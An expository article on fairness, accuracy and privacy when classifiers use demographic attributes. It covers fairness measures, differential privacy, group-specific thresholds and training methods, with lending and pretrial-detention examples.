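# Fairness, accuracy and privacy when classifiers use demographic attributes

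## What fairness, accuracy and privacy mean for a classifier

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use classifiers, which are rules that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Most modern classifiers are computer programs that learn their rule from past cases. Many researchers have studied whether these programs make more mistakes, or more serious ones, for some groups of people than for others, and how to correct the difference. Researchers in educational testing worked out fairness criteria similar to today's in the 1960s and 1970s, before machine learning was widely used.

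A demographic attribute is a recorded or estimated characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, used to divide people into groups. Using the attribute can make a classifier more accurate, and without it, it is hard to tell which group the remaining errors affect. Many people would also rather keep this information private, and others can use it against them.

### Classifiers, labels, scores and thresholds

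A bank that receives loan applications, for example, knows some features $X$ of each applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. It wants to know the label $Y$, the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The bank has both $X$ and $Y$ for past borrowers, and a learning algorithm uses those records, the training data, to find a rule that links $X$ to $Y$. The rule usually first produces a score $R$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The bank then uses a threshold $t$ to turn the score into a decision $\hat Y$, approving the loan ($\hat Y=1$) when $R>t$.

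The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, and the scores are the true probabilities, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors. Lenders rarely face equal costs. *Classification*, a chapter in the online textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, assumes in its credit-scoring case study that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. On that assumption, a loan breaks even when the probability of repayment is 6/7, so the profit-maximizing threshold is about 86 percent.

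A label records something measurable, which may differ from what people care about. In the Federal Reserve data behind that case study, a bad outcome means a person fell 90 days late on an account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. Tools meant to predict reoffending typically predict re-arrest. They also treat the bad outcome as the positive one, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as dangerous, while in lending it is a loan that goes unpaid. The formulas below follow the lending convention, in which 1 is the favorable outcome.

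### Where the attribute enters

A demographic attribute can come into the life of a classifier at four points:

- **Collection.** An organization asks people for the attribute, takes it from existing records, or estimates it from other data.
- **Training.** The learning algorithm uses the attribute, either as one more feature or as a way to check and adjust the rule while it learns.
- **Prediction.** The finished classifier receives the attribute of each new person. A classifier that does so is group-aware. One that does not is group-blind, even if its developers used the attribute in training.
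- **Audit.** Someone compares the decisions and their errors across groups.

Developers can allow some of these uses and forbid others, so the question "does the model use race?" has no single answer. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a method that separates the uses clearly. It leaves an existing score unchanged and adjusts the decisions based on it. Calculating the adjustment requires past records that contain the score, the attribute and the true outcome. Applying it to a new applicant requires only the score and the attribute. An audit of error rates requires the decision, the outcome and the attribute.

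A developer who never collects a demographic attribute, and has no substitute for it, cannot audit the classifier by group or do anything else that requires the attribute. The classifier may still use group membership, because many ordinary features correlate weakly with the attribute and together can predict it well. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history can reveal far more about a person's gender than one such visit. A learning algorithm will tend to infer group membership from such features if doing so improves its accuracy.

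### Accuracy and the fairness measures

Accuracy is the share of people whom the classifier gets right:

$$\Pr[\hat Y = Y]$$

Accuracy is the usual measure of whether a classifier is useful, but it can be high overall even when the classifier does poorly on a smaller group. Suppose a classifier is right for 95 percent of a majority that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 60 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 91.5 percent. The fairness measures therefore compare groups. Below, $A$ is the demographic attribute, and $a$ and $b$ are any two of its values.

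Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=a] = \Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=b]$$

This formula does not include the true outcome, and Hardt and colleagues base two objections on that. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as the approval rates matched. And if repayment rates differ between groups, the measure rules out even a perfect classifier that approves exactly the people who will repay. Defenders of demographic parity can answer that recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past injustice, in which case matching them is a poor standard of fairness, but no formula can settle this disagreement about the label.

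Equal opportunity brings in the outcome. It requires equal true-positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a] = \Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=b]$$

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, which makes false-positive rates equal as well:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a] = \Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b] \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

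A perfect classifier always passes both tests, but a useless one that approves everybody also passes them. The measures therefore mean little unless they are considered together with accuracy.

Calibration concerns the score. Among people with the same score $r$, a share $r$ should turn out to have the positive outcome, in every group:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a] = r$$

If a score of 0.8 meant 80 percent repayment in one group and 65 percent in another, a loan officer would have a reason to treat equal scores differently. Calibration within each group prevents this, and it often occurs without special effort. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This generally happens only when the features let the model detect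 group membership, so removing every trace of the attribute can break calibration.

The measures also conflict with one another. When groups differ in their base rate (the share of people with the positive outcome), no score can be calibrated in each group and satisfy equalized odds unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for a version of equalized odds that requires average scores to be equal across groups among people with the same true outcome.

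When two groups repay loans at different rates, a yes-or-no decision can satisfy equalized odds and still make approval a less reliable sign of repayment in one group. Suppose 50 percent of applicants in the first group would repay and 30 percent in the second, and a bank approves 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in both, so that equalized odds holds. Of every 100 applicants in the first group, the bank approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters, so 80 percent of approved loans are repaid. In the second group it approves 24 repayers and 14 defaulters, so only 63 percent are repaid.

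The theorem applies to a single score or a single set of decisions, so a bank can still keep a calibrated score while setting a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score with these same base rates. At every common threshold, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 made both groups' false-positive rates 26.9 percent. Equalizing both kinds of error generally requires some random decisions as well as separate thresholds. In either case, the classifier has to use the applicant's group.

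The choice of measure should depend on how the decision affects people. The same book suggests that false negatives may matter most in a medical screening test that leads only to further examination, while false positives matter most in deciding whether to detain someone.

### Three meanings of privacy

People use "privacy" for at least three different protections here, and a method that delivers one may do nothing for the others.

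In everyday use, privacy means not having to disclose information about oneself. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe information privacy as a person's right to some control over how others gather and use their data. An applicant who leaves the ethnicity box blank on a bank's form exercises privacy in this sense, whatever the bank later does with its model.

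Privacy can also mean that an attacker can't tell from a model whether a given person's record was in its training data. Working this out is called membership inference. It can matter a good deal because, if a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns their diagnosis.

Finally, a person may not want anyone to infer their attribute. Attribute inference means working out a hidden characteristic from a model, its outputs or its decisions. The person may never have disclosed the attribute to anyone and may not be in any training set. For example, a lender can guess an applicant's ethnicity from their surname and address even if the applicant left the ethnicity box blank.

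Encryption and access controls do not fully protect privacy either. They keep outsiders away from stored records, but *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) points out that an attacker can draw inferences from a published statistic or model without breaking into the system.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the leading formal guarantee against that kind of leak. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model with added noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

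$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The other parameter, $\delta$ (delta), is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually set below one divided by the number of records. Leaving $\delta$ aside, at $\varepsilon=1$ one person's data can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether someone is in the dataset can therefore end up no more than about 73 percent sure. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows, and at $\varepsilon=5$ the factor is about 148. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses $\varepsilon=5$ for most of its experiments.

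Randomized response, an old survey technique that Fioretto and colleagues use as their first example, shows how noise can protect individuals and still leave useful statistics. Suppose a survey asks whether people have a disability. Each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. A person with a disability says yes with probability 3/4, and a person without one says yes with probability 1/4. Having a disability therefore changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three, which corresponds to a privacy budget of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). A yes doesn't prove that the respondent has a disability, but if 800 of 2,000 people say yes, the analyst can use these probabilities to estimate that 600 have one.

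In this version, noise is added before the data leaves the respondent, so the protection also covers disclosure, at least partly. More often, a trusted organization holds the true records and adds noise only to what it releases. This usually reduces accuracy less, but people still have to disclose the attribute to the organization.

Privacy budgets add up across releases, so two releases at $\varepsilon=1$ from the same data carry a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$. The guarantee also covers groups, but it weakens as the group grows, to $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ people together. Five relatives in a dataset with a budget of 1 have a joint factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and for a demographic group of thousands the bound is too loose to be meaningful. This weakening is deliberate, because a procedure that hid what thousands of records have in common could not produce useful statistics.

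Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from one person's record, but not what they can infer about that person from population patterns. In the standard example, a smoker joins a medical study in the 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer, who knows that he smokes, raises his premiums. He is worse off, but the study would have reached the same finding without him. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's own data caused it.

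A model trained with differential privacy may learn that certain surnames and neighborhoods go with a certain ethnicity, and anyone can then apply the pattern to a person who was never in the data. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) points out that a model can barely depend on any one record and still be quite accurate about an individual's private information. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which sets a precise limit on membership inference but limits only the part of attribute inference that comes from the person's own record. Protecting someone whose ethnicity a lender has guessed correctly takes other means, such as rules on how lenders may use the guess.

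### The problem

In 2019, Apple Card users and journalists raised concerns that the card's algorithm gave women much lower credit limits than men with similar or weaker finances. The algorithm did not take gender as an input, a choice meant to protect privacy and promote fairness. According to *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), leaving gender out made it harder to audit the system and correct any bias, since features that correlate with gender could still produce disparities. Other developers face the same problem, because finding and correcting a disparity usually requires the data they are supposed to avoid under privacy rules.

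## Giving the classifier group membership at prediction time

Leaving a demographic attribute out of a credit model makes the model hard to audit and can also make it less accurate, because the same feature may predict repayment differently in different groups. A short credit history might predict missed payments among lifelong residents of a country but very little among recent immigrants. A group-blind classifier has to treat the feature the same way for everyone. Since it learns from pooled records, it mostly learns how the feature relates to repayment in the larger group.

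In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but a high value means a good outcome in the majority and a bad one in the minority. The most accurate classifier that ignores group membership classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly.

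### A lending example

Differences between groups are usually less dramatic than that, and using them has mixed effects on fairness. For example, in an invented population of 1,000 loan applicants, the bank has one signal, high or low, for each applicant. A wrong approval costs as much as a wrong refusal, so the bank's best policy is to approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

| Group and signal | Applicants | Would repay | Repayment rate |
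|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| A, low | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| B, high | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| B, low | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A group-blind bank sees only the signals. Of the 500 applicants with a high signal, 410 would repay (82 percent), and of the 500 with a low signal, 180 would (36 percent). The most accurate group-blind rule therefore approves only high-signal applicants. It makes 270 mistakes, an error rate of 27 percent overall, 25 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B. Most of the extra mistakes in B are refusals of low-signal applicants who would have repaid. Group A has four times as many low-signal applicants as B, so even if all 100 of B's repaid, the repayment rate among all low-signal applicants would be only 44 percent, and the bank would still refuse them.

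A bank that knows each applicant's group can see that B's low-signal applicants are good risks. The most accurate group-aware rule approves them along with everyone who has a high signal. The overall error rate falls to 25 percent, which is also the rate within each group. But the bank now approves everyone in B, so B's true-positive rate is 100 percent, while A's stays at 72.7 percent.

To equalize the true-positive rates, the bank can approve only some of B's low-signal applicants. It has no way to tell them apart, so it has to choose by lottery. Approving about 32 percent of them brings B's true-positive rate to 72.7 percent as well, at an overall error of 26.4 percent. No other rule with equal true-positive rates is as accurate. (A group-blind bank could equalize the rates only by ignoring the signal altogether.)

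| Rule | Error: all | Error: A / B | True-positive rate: A / B | Approval rate: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, most accurate | 27% | 25% / 35% | 72.7% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Group-aware, most accurate | 25% | 25% / 25% | 72.7% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Group-aware, equal opportunity | 26.4% | 25% / 31.8% | 72.7% / 72.7% | 50% / 66% |

Knowing each applicant's group makes the bank's decisions more accurate, but whether it makes them fairer depends on the measure of fairness. The most accurate group-aware rule closes a ten-point gap in error rates. It also moves B's true-positive rate from 13 points below the other group's to 27 points above it. The group-blind rule satisfies demographic parity exactly, because it approves half of each group, and the group-aware rule does much worse on that measure.

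Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, proved that when fairness means similar error rates across groups and the other inputs are "group-balanced", excluding group identity is worse however the designer weighs fairness against accuracy. Inputs are strictly group-balanced when the rule that is best for each group gives that group the lower error rate. The lending signal meets this condition. Approving only high signals is best for A and gives error rates of 25 percent in A and 35 percent in B, while approving everyone is best for B and gives 45 percent in A and 25 percent in B. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates the result, saying that excluding group identity is sure to make things worse if and only if the inputs are strictly group-balanced. Otherwise, whether exclusion makes things worse can depend on what the designer values.

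### Why separate thresholds maximize accuracy under a parity requirement

A bank can use group membership to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, to set different thresholds, or both. In the lending example, the most accurate group-aware rule needs group membership only for the estimate. Once the bank knows that a low signal means a 30 percent chance of repaying in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B, it applies the same 50 percent threshold to everyone. Separate thresholds become useful when the bank must also meet a parity requirement.

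Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that under some common requirements, separate thresholds are the best any rule can do. They were writing about pretrial detention, but the mathematics is the same for loans. Let $p(x,a)$ be the probability that an applicant with features $x$ in group $a$ repays, $d(x,a)$ the probability that the bank approves them, and $c$ the repayment probability at which a loan breaks even. The value of a rule is

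$$u(d)=\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,A)\,\big(p(X,A)-c\big)\big]$$

so each approval adds the difference between that person's repayment probability and the break-even point. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that maximizing accuracy is the special case $c=1/2$. Without a fairness requirement, the bank should approve everyone for whom $p$ is above $c$, and one threshold is enough.

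Suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity, and the best rule approves some share $q$ of each group. If the rule refused an applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying and approved someone in the same group with a 50 percent chance, the bank could swap the two decisions. The approval rate would stay the same and the value would rise by 0.2. The best rule therefore ranks the applicants in each group by their probability of repayment $p$ and approves the top share $q$, which amounts to setting a threshold for each group. The thresholds usually differ because the groups have different distributions of $p$.

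The argument for equal opportunity needs one more step, because swapping applicants one for one can change the true-positive rate. Suppose the bank approves 12 applicants with a 50 percent chance of repaying, of whom 6 repay, and refuses 8 applicants in the same group with a 75 percent chance, of whom 6 would also repay. If it approves the 8 instead of the 12, it still approves 6 repayers, but the number of defaulters drops from 6 to 2. Again, the bank can always make such an exchange unless it already selects applicants within the group by a threshold on their chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar argument for equal false-positive rates, in which they hold the number of approved defaulters fixed and exchange less likely repayers for a larger number of more likely ones.

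The proofs assume that no large block of people shares the same probability. B's low-signal applicants are such a block, so the bank in the example needs a lottery. Lipton and colleagues extended the result from exact parity to rules that cap the gap between approval rates, or that require one group's rate to be at least some percentage of the other's. To narrow the gap, a bank that starts from the most accurate rule should approve the refused applicants in one group who are most likely to repay, and refuse the approved applicants in the other who are least likely to repay.

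The result does not cover fairness measures that require approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group. Suppose everyone in one group has a 70 percent chance of repaying, while the other group has 100 people at 60 percent and 100 at 90 percent. If the bank approves everyone, 70 percent of loans are repaid in the first group and 75 percent in the second. Raising the second group's threshold widens the difference. To match the rates while lending to both groups, the bank would have to refuse half of the second group's best applicants. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) found that the optimal rule for this kind of measure can be an upper limit, which approves people below a cutoff and rejects better-qualified members of the same group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that earlier optimality theorems considered only lower limits.

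Even with optimal thresholds, achieving parity can substantially worsen other outcomes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect on violent crime using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict violent reoffending and assumed that the court would detain the riskiest 30 percent. Adding race to the model did not improve its predictions, so here race was useful only for setting thresholds. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white ones. Equalizing detention rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9 percent, and 17 percent of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. Equalizing false-positive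 rates raised violent crime by an estimated 7 percent. These estimates come from one county and hold the number of detainees fixed. A court could instead detain fewer people from every group, or replace detention with supervision, so that mistakes do less harm.

### Adjusting an existing score

Hardt and colleagues showed how to find such thresholds without retraining the model. Their method, known as post-processing, begins with each group's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A higher curve means that the score separates repayers from defaulters better in that group.

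For equal opportunity, the developer needs a point on each curve at the same height. They try different heights, add up the losses from the resulting mistakes, and choose the height with the lowest total. If the curves are continuous, each point corresponds to one threshold, so the decisions involve no randomness.

Equalized odds requires both rates to match, so all groups must be at the same point in the plot. The groups' curves may not cross at a useful point, so the method randomizes between two thresholds. Within a group, the bank refuses everyone below the lower threshold, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. This lets the bank reach any point on the straight line between two points of the group's curve, and more randomness lets it reach points below that line. The bank then picks the best point that every group can reach, so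 the group with the least accurate predictions limits how good that point can be.

In the lending example, the signal is slightly more informative in A than in B, so the bank has to make its decisions about A worse to satisfy equalized odds. The most accurate rule that does so randomly approves about 82 percent of A's high-signal applicants and 2 percent of its low-signal ones. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Applicants in B get the same decisions as under the group-blind rule, but overall error rises from 27 percent to 31.8 percent.

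Hardt and colleagues also found that equalized odds reduced profit much more than equal opportunity did in a case study of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the attribute. They assumed that a loan breaks even when the borrower has an 82 percent chance of repaying it, and compared each rule with the most profitable one, which sets a separate threshold for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
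|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Knowing an applicant's race was therefore worth less than 1 percent of profit to the lender. It mainly made equal opportunity possible, which cost about 7 percent of profit. The exact figures depend on the broad definition of default in these data, which counts falling behind on any account. That is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

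Using any account avoids a problem that most lenders have. Calculating a true-positive rate requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid, and a lender never observes this for its own loans. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which studies group-specific thresholds, includes a version for lending and hiring that assigns no loss to rejections. The lender can then calculate its loss, but still not its true-positive rate.

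The adjustment can only be as good as the score it starts from. If the score is the true probability given all the features and the group, the adjusted rule is the best possible one with equalized odds or equal opportunity. If the score is only close to that, the rule's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat R,R^*)$$

for losses scaled between 0 and 1. Here $\hat R$ is the score the bank has, $R^*$ is the ideal score, and $d_K$ is the largest difference between the shares of people that the two scores put above any threshold, within any group and outcome.

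In experiments on US census data, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that a single model, with its thresholds adjusted for each group, matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity. The others included models trained with more elaborate methods, such as altering the training data or building the fairness requirement into training, which many researchers had for years assumed would do better. The study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, covered 11,000 models and 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, on six tabular datasets, mostly from the census. To keep a better underlying model from looking like a better fairness method, Cruz and Hardt first removed each method's effect by choosing the group thresholds that maximized accuracy. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to allow different amounts of disparity.

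Hardt helped invent the method that performed best, but he and Cruz ran a large comparison and searched extensively for good settings for the competing methods. Still, theorists have constructed cases in which post-processing is far from optimal, though none seemed to arise in these data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where scores may be further from true probabilities. Their datasets were also large, and thresholds are uncertain in small ones. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, warn that estimated thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, and that in small samples there may be no thresholds that appear to meet the requirements.

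### Training a separate classifier for each group

Adjusting thresholds cannot repair a score that ranks people badly, as in the extreme case at the start of this section, where the score puts the minority in exactly the wrong order. Adding group membership as a feature may not help either. A linear classifier gives each feature one weight and adds up the results, so a group feature can raise or lower everyone's score in a group but can't reverse the effect of another feature. Dwork and colleagues point out that no linear classifier can do better than chance on both groups in the extreme case, even with group membership as a feature. The lending example is easier because raising every score in group B is enough to get its low-signal applicants approved.

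They call the loss from sharing a classifier the cost of coupling. For a type of classifier $\mathcal C$ and $K$ groups, it is the largest possible difference, over all populations $D$, between the loss of the best shared classifier and that of the best set of separate ones:

$$\max_D\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\ell_D(c)-\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K\in\mathcal C}\ell_D(c_1,\dots,c_K)\Big]$$

In the worst case, a single linear classifier that takes group membership as an input has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than separate linear classifiers for each group. To prove this, let one feature and the group each take the values 0 and 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the outcome be positive when exactly one of the two is 1. No straight line separates the positive combinations from the negative ones, so any single linear classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of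 the population, while a separate one for each group makes no errors. The same lower bound of 1/4 on the increase in loss holds for linear regression with squared error and for decision trees of limited size. The bound is for a worst-case population, so it does not predict how much a real lender would gain from separate classifiers.

Dwork and colleagues propose "decoupled" classifiers instead. The developer splits the data by group and trains several classifiers on each part, each approving a different number of people. The developer then tries every combination of one classifier per group and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss, a formula that states how much accuracy to give up for fairness. For demographic parity it could be

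$$L=\lambda\cdot\text{error}+(1-\lambda)\sum_k\big|s_k-\bar s\big|$$

where $s_k$ is the approval rate in group $k$, $\bar s$ is the average of these rates, and $\lambda$ is the weight on accuracy. Applied to the lending example, this formula favors the most accurate group-aware rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.96. At any lower weight, the two-point gain in accuracy does not make up for approving half of A and all of B.

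The search is sure to find the best combination only if the joint loss is monotonic, meaning that fewer mistakes in a group never increase the loss when the number of approvals stays the same. Some natural loss formulas are not monotonic. If a loss puts more weight on the gap between two groups' error rates than on the errors themselves, the easiest way to reduce it may be to make more mistakes about the group that is doing better. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who closes a gap in test results by teaching the stronger students badly.

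Splitting the data also leaves the classifiers for small groups with few records to train on. Each group's classifier can also learn from the other groups' records, weighted by a factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which is a form of transfer learning. A weight of 0 ignores the other groups, and a weight of 1 counts all records equally. The best weight is smaller when the group has many records of its own, or when classifiers that do well in one group tend to do poorly in another.

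Dwork and colleagues tried the method on 47 public datasets, although their detailed results refer to 45. Decoupling with transfer learning improved performance on many of them and reduced it on far fewer. Without transfer learning, a single linear model given group membership as an input did significantly better than separate models on a number of datasets. The "sensitive" attribute in these tests was the first suitable two-valued feature, such as a person's sex or the row of the white king in a chess position. The results therefore show that the method can work, but provide little evidence about how much real demographic groups would gain.

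Giving a classifier group membership can also make its predictions worse. The best possible group-aware classifier is at least as accurate as the best group-blind one, since it can ignore the attribute, but a model trained on limited data may not reach that accuracy. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) found that adding group attributes to clinical prediction models made predictions worse for some groups. It proposes an audit that compares each group's results with and without the attribute.

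### Several attributes at once

Equal treatment by race and by sex separately does not guarantee equal treatment for combinations of the two. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 80 percent of white women and black men but 20 percent of white men and black women. Half of each race and half of each sex get loans, so demographic parity holds for both attributes, even though most applicants in two of the four groups are rejected.

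Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, showed that the threshold result also holds for such combinations. If the classifier may use all the attributes, the most accurate fair rule sets one constant threshold for each combination. This is true for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false-positive rates and equal accuracy, whether the requirement is exact or approximate. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) shows that with more than two outcomes, the best rule adjusts each outcome's score according to the person's group and picks the highest, breaking ties at random.

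Jiang and Dobriban's method handles several attributes and several fairness measures at once. It selects target error rates for each group from those the group's ROC curve allows, then mixes thresholds to reach them while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On criminal-justice and census income data, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal reliability of positive decisions at the same time, with little loss of accuracy. The impossibility theorems rule out satisfying all three exactly at once in most populations.

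The number of groups grows quickly, however, when attributes are combined. Two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands make 40 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per group. A true-positive rate estimated from the repayers among 25 people is too uncertain to use for setting a threshold. The theorems assume that the developer knows the true probabilities, which is hard to defend when there are many small groups.

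### The objection that thresholds treat equal people unequally

Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that with race-specific thresholds, a court may release a black defendant and detain a white defendant who is just as risky. Many people think this is unfair, whatever its effect on group averages. A single threshold applies the same standard to everyone, and in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' analysis it also prevents the most crime.

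One reply is that people with equal scores may pose different risks. In the lending example, a low signal means a 30 percent chance of repayment in A and a 60 percent chance in B. A bank that treats the two alike refuses people in B who would probably repay. Using group membership corrects this by letting the bank hold everyone to the same 50 percent standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a similar example from criminal justice, where stable housing might predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white defendants. A risk model that includes race can account for this difference.

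This reply is convincing only when the score is miscalibrated for one of the groups. If the score is calibrated in each group, equal scores already mean equal probabilities. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, was close to calibrated in each group in Broward County. Among people with a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended. Using different thresholds for such a score doesn't correct an error in it, so it needs another justification. So does the equal-opportunity rule in the lending example. Under that rule, the lender refuses 68 of B's low-signal applicants, each with a 60 percent chance of repaying, only because approving them would raise B's true-positive rate above A's. The lender chooses them by lottery, so it also treats identical people in the same group differently.

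Calibration doesn't fully settle the matter, because the recorded outcome may be biased. If police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, black defendants may be arrested more often than white defendants who commit the same crimes, and groups with equal arrest rates would then be committing crimes at different rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this less of a concern for violent crime, where arrest patterns roughly match what victims report.

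A calibrated score can also be much less precise for one group than another. In an example from the same paper, 20 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. The score uses prior arrests to separate black defendants with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but it doesn't use such information for white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court never detains a white defendant. The best solution here is to improve the score for white defendants, which using separate thresholds would not do.

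Hardt and colleagues defend separate thresholds on different grounds. When a score predicts poorly for a group, a single threshold puts the burden on qualified members of that group, who can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity shifts the burden to the lender, who can collect better data. This is a reason to use separate thresholds even with a calibrated score, but it rests on a view about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. It also means that applicants with equal chances of repaying will sometimes get different decisions, and some of those who lose out will be in the other group. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, suggest limiting this by also requiring similar people to receive similar scores, which in their experiments seemed to keep the classifier from penalizing individuals arbitrarily.

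Data on scores and outcomes often can't show which of these arguments applies. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two constructed situations. In one, the score directly uses race, or a stand-in such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses only income, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ by race. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but the joint statistics of score, outcome and race are identical, so no test based on those three alone can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the features mean and how they came to be related to race.

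## Using the attribute in training but not in prediction

Group thresholds work only if the lender knows each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Some lenders are not allowed to ask, and some applicants would rather not answer. A common compromise is to use the attribute in training but not as an input to the finished classifier, which is then group-blind. The developer still needs past records that include the attribute, but new applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and any two with the same features have the same chance of a loan.

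### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) developed a widely used way to train a classifier with a demographic attribute that it doesn't need for prediction, in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Their method turns a fairness requirement into a series of problems of minimizing mistakes when some records have more weight than others. Most standard learning algorithms can already solve such problems, so the method works with almost any of them.

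The method treats training as a game. One player, the learner, chooses classifiers, and the other sets a price on each fairness violation. If $Q$ is a mixture of classifiers, the game is

$$\min_Q\;\max_{\lambda}\;\Big[\text{error}(Q)+\sum_k \lambda_k\big(\text{gap}_k(Q)-\epsilon\big)\Big]$$

where $\text{gap}_k$ is a difference between groups, such as A's true-positive rate minus B's, $\epsilon$ is the gap the developer will tolerate, and the prices $\lambda_k$ are at least zero and add up to no more than a fixed ceiling. Each round has three steps:

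1. The method converts the current prices into weights on the training records. If A's true-positive rate is too high, approving a repayer in B earns a bonus and approving one in A incurs a charge.
2. The learner trains a classifier that minimizes the weighted mistakes.
3. The other player measures the gaps this classifier leaves, raises the price of those above the tolerance, and lowers the others.

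After many rounds, the method returns a mixture of all the classifiers it has trained. To decide on an applicant, the lender applies one of them at random. The mixture is necessary because single rounds tend to overshoot, with one classifier favoring A and the next favoring B. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture approaches the most accurate mixture that meets the requirement. The proof assumes that the learner solves every weighted problem exactly, which real algorithms often fail to do. For lenders who dislike the randomness, Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version that tries a grid of penalties and returns a single classifier.

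A developer needs the attribute only to set the weights and measure the gaps. The developer can also include it as a feature, which makes the resulting classifier group-aware.

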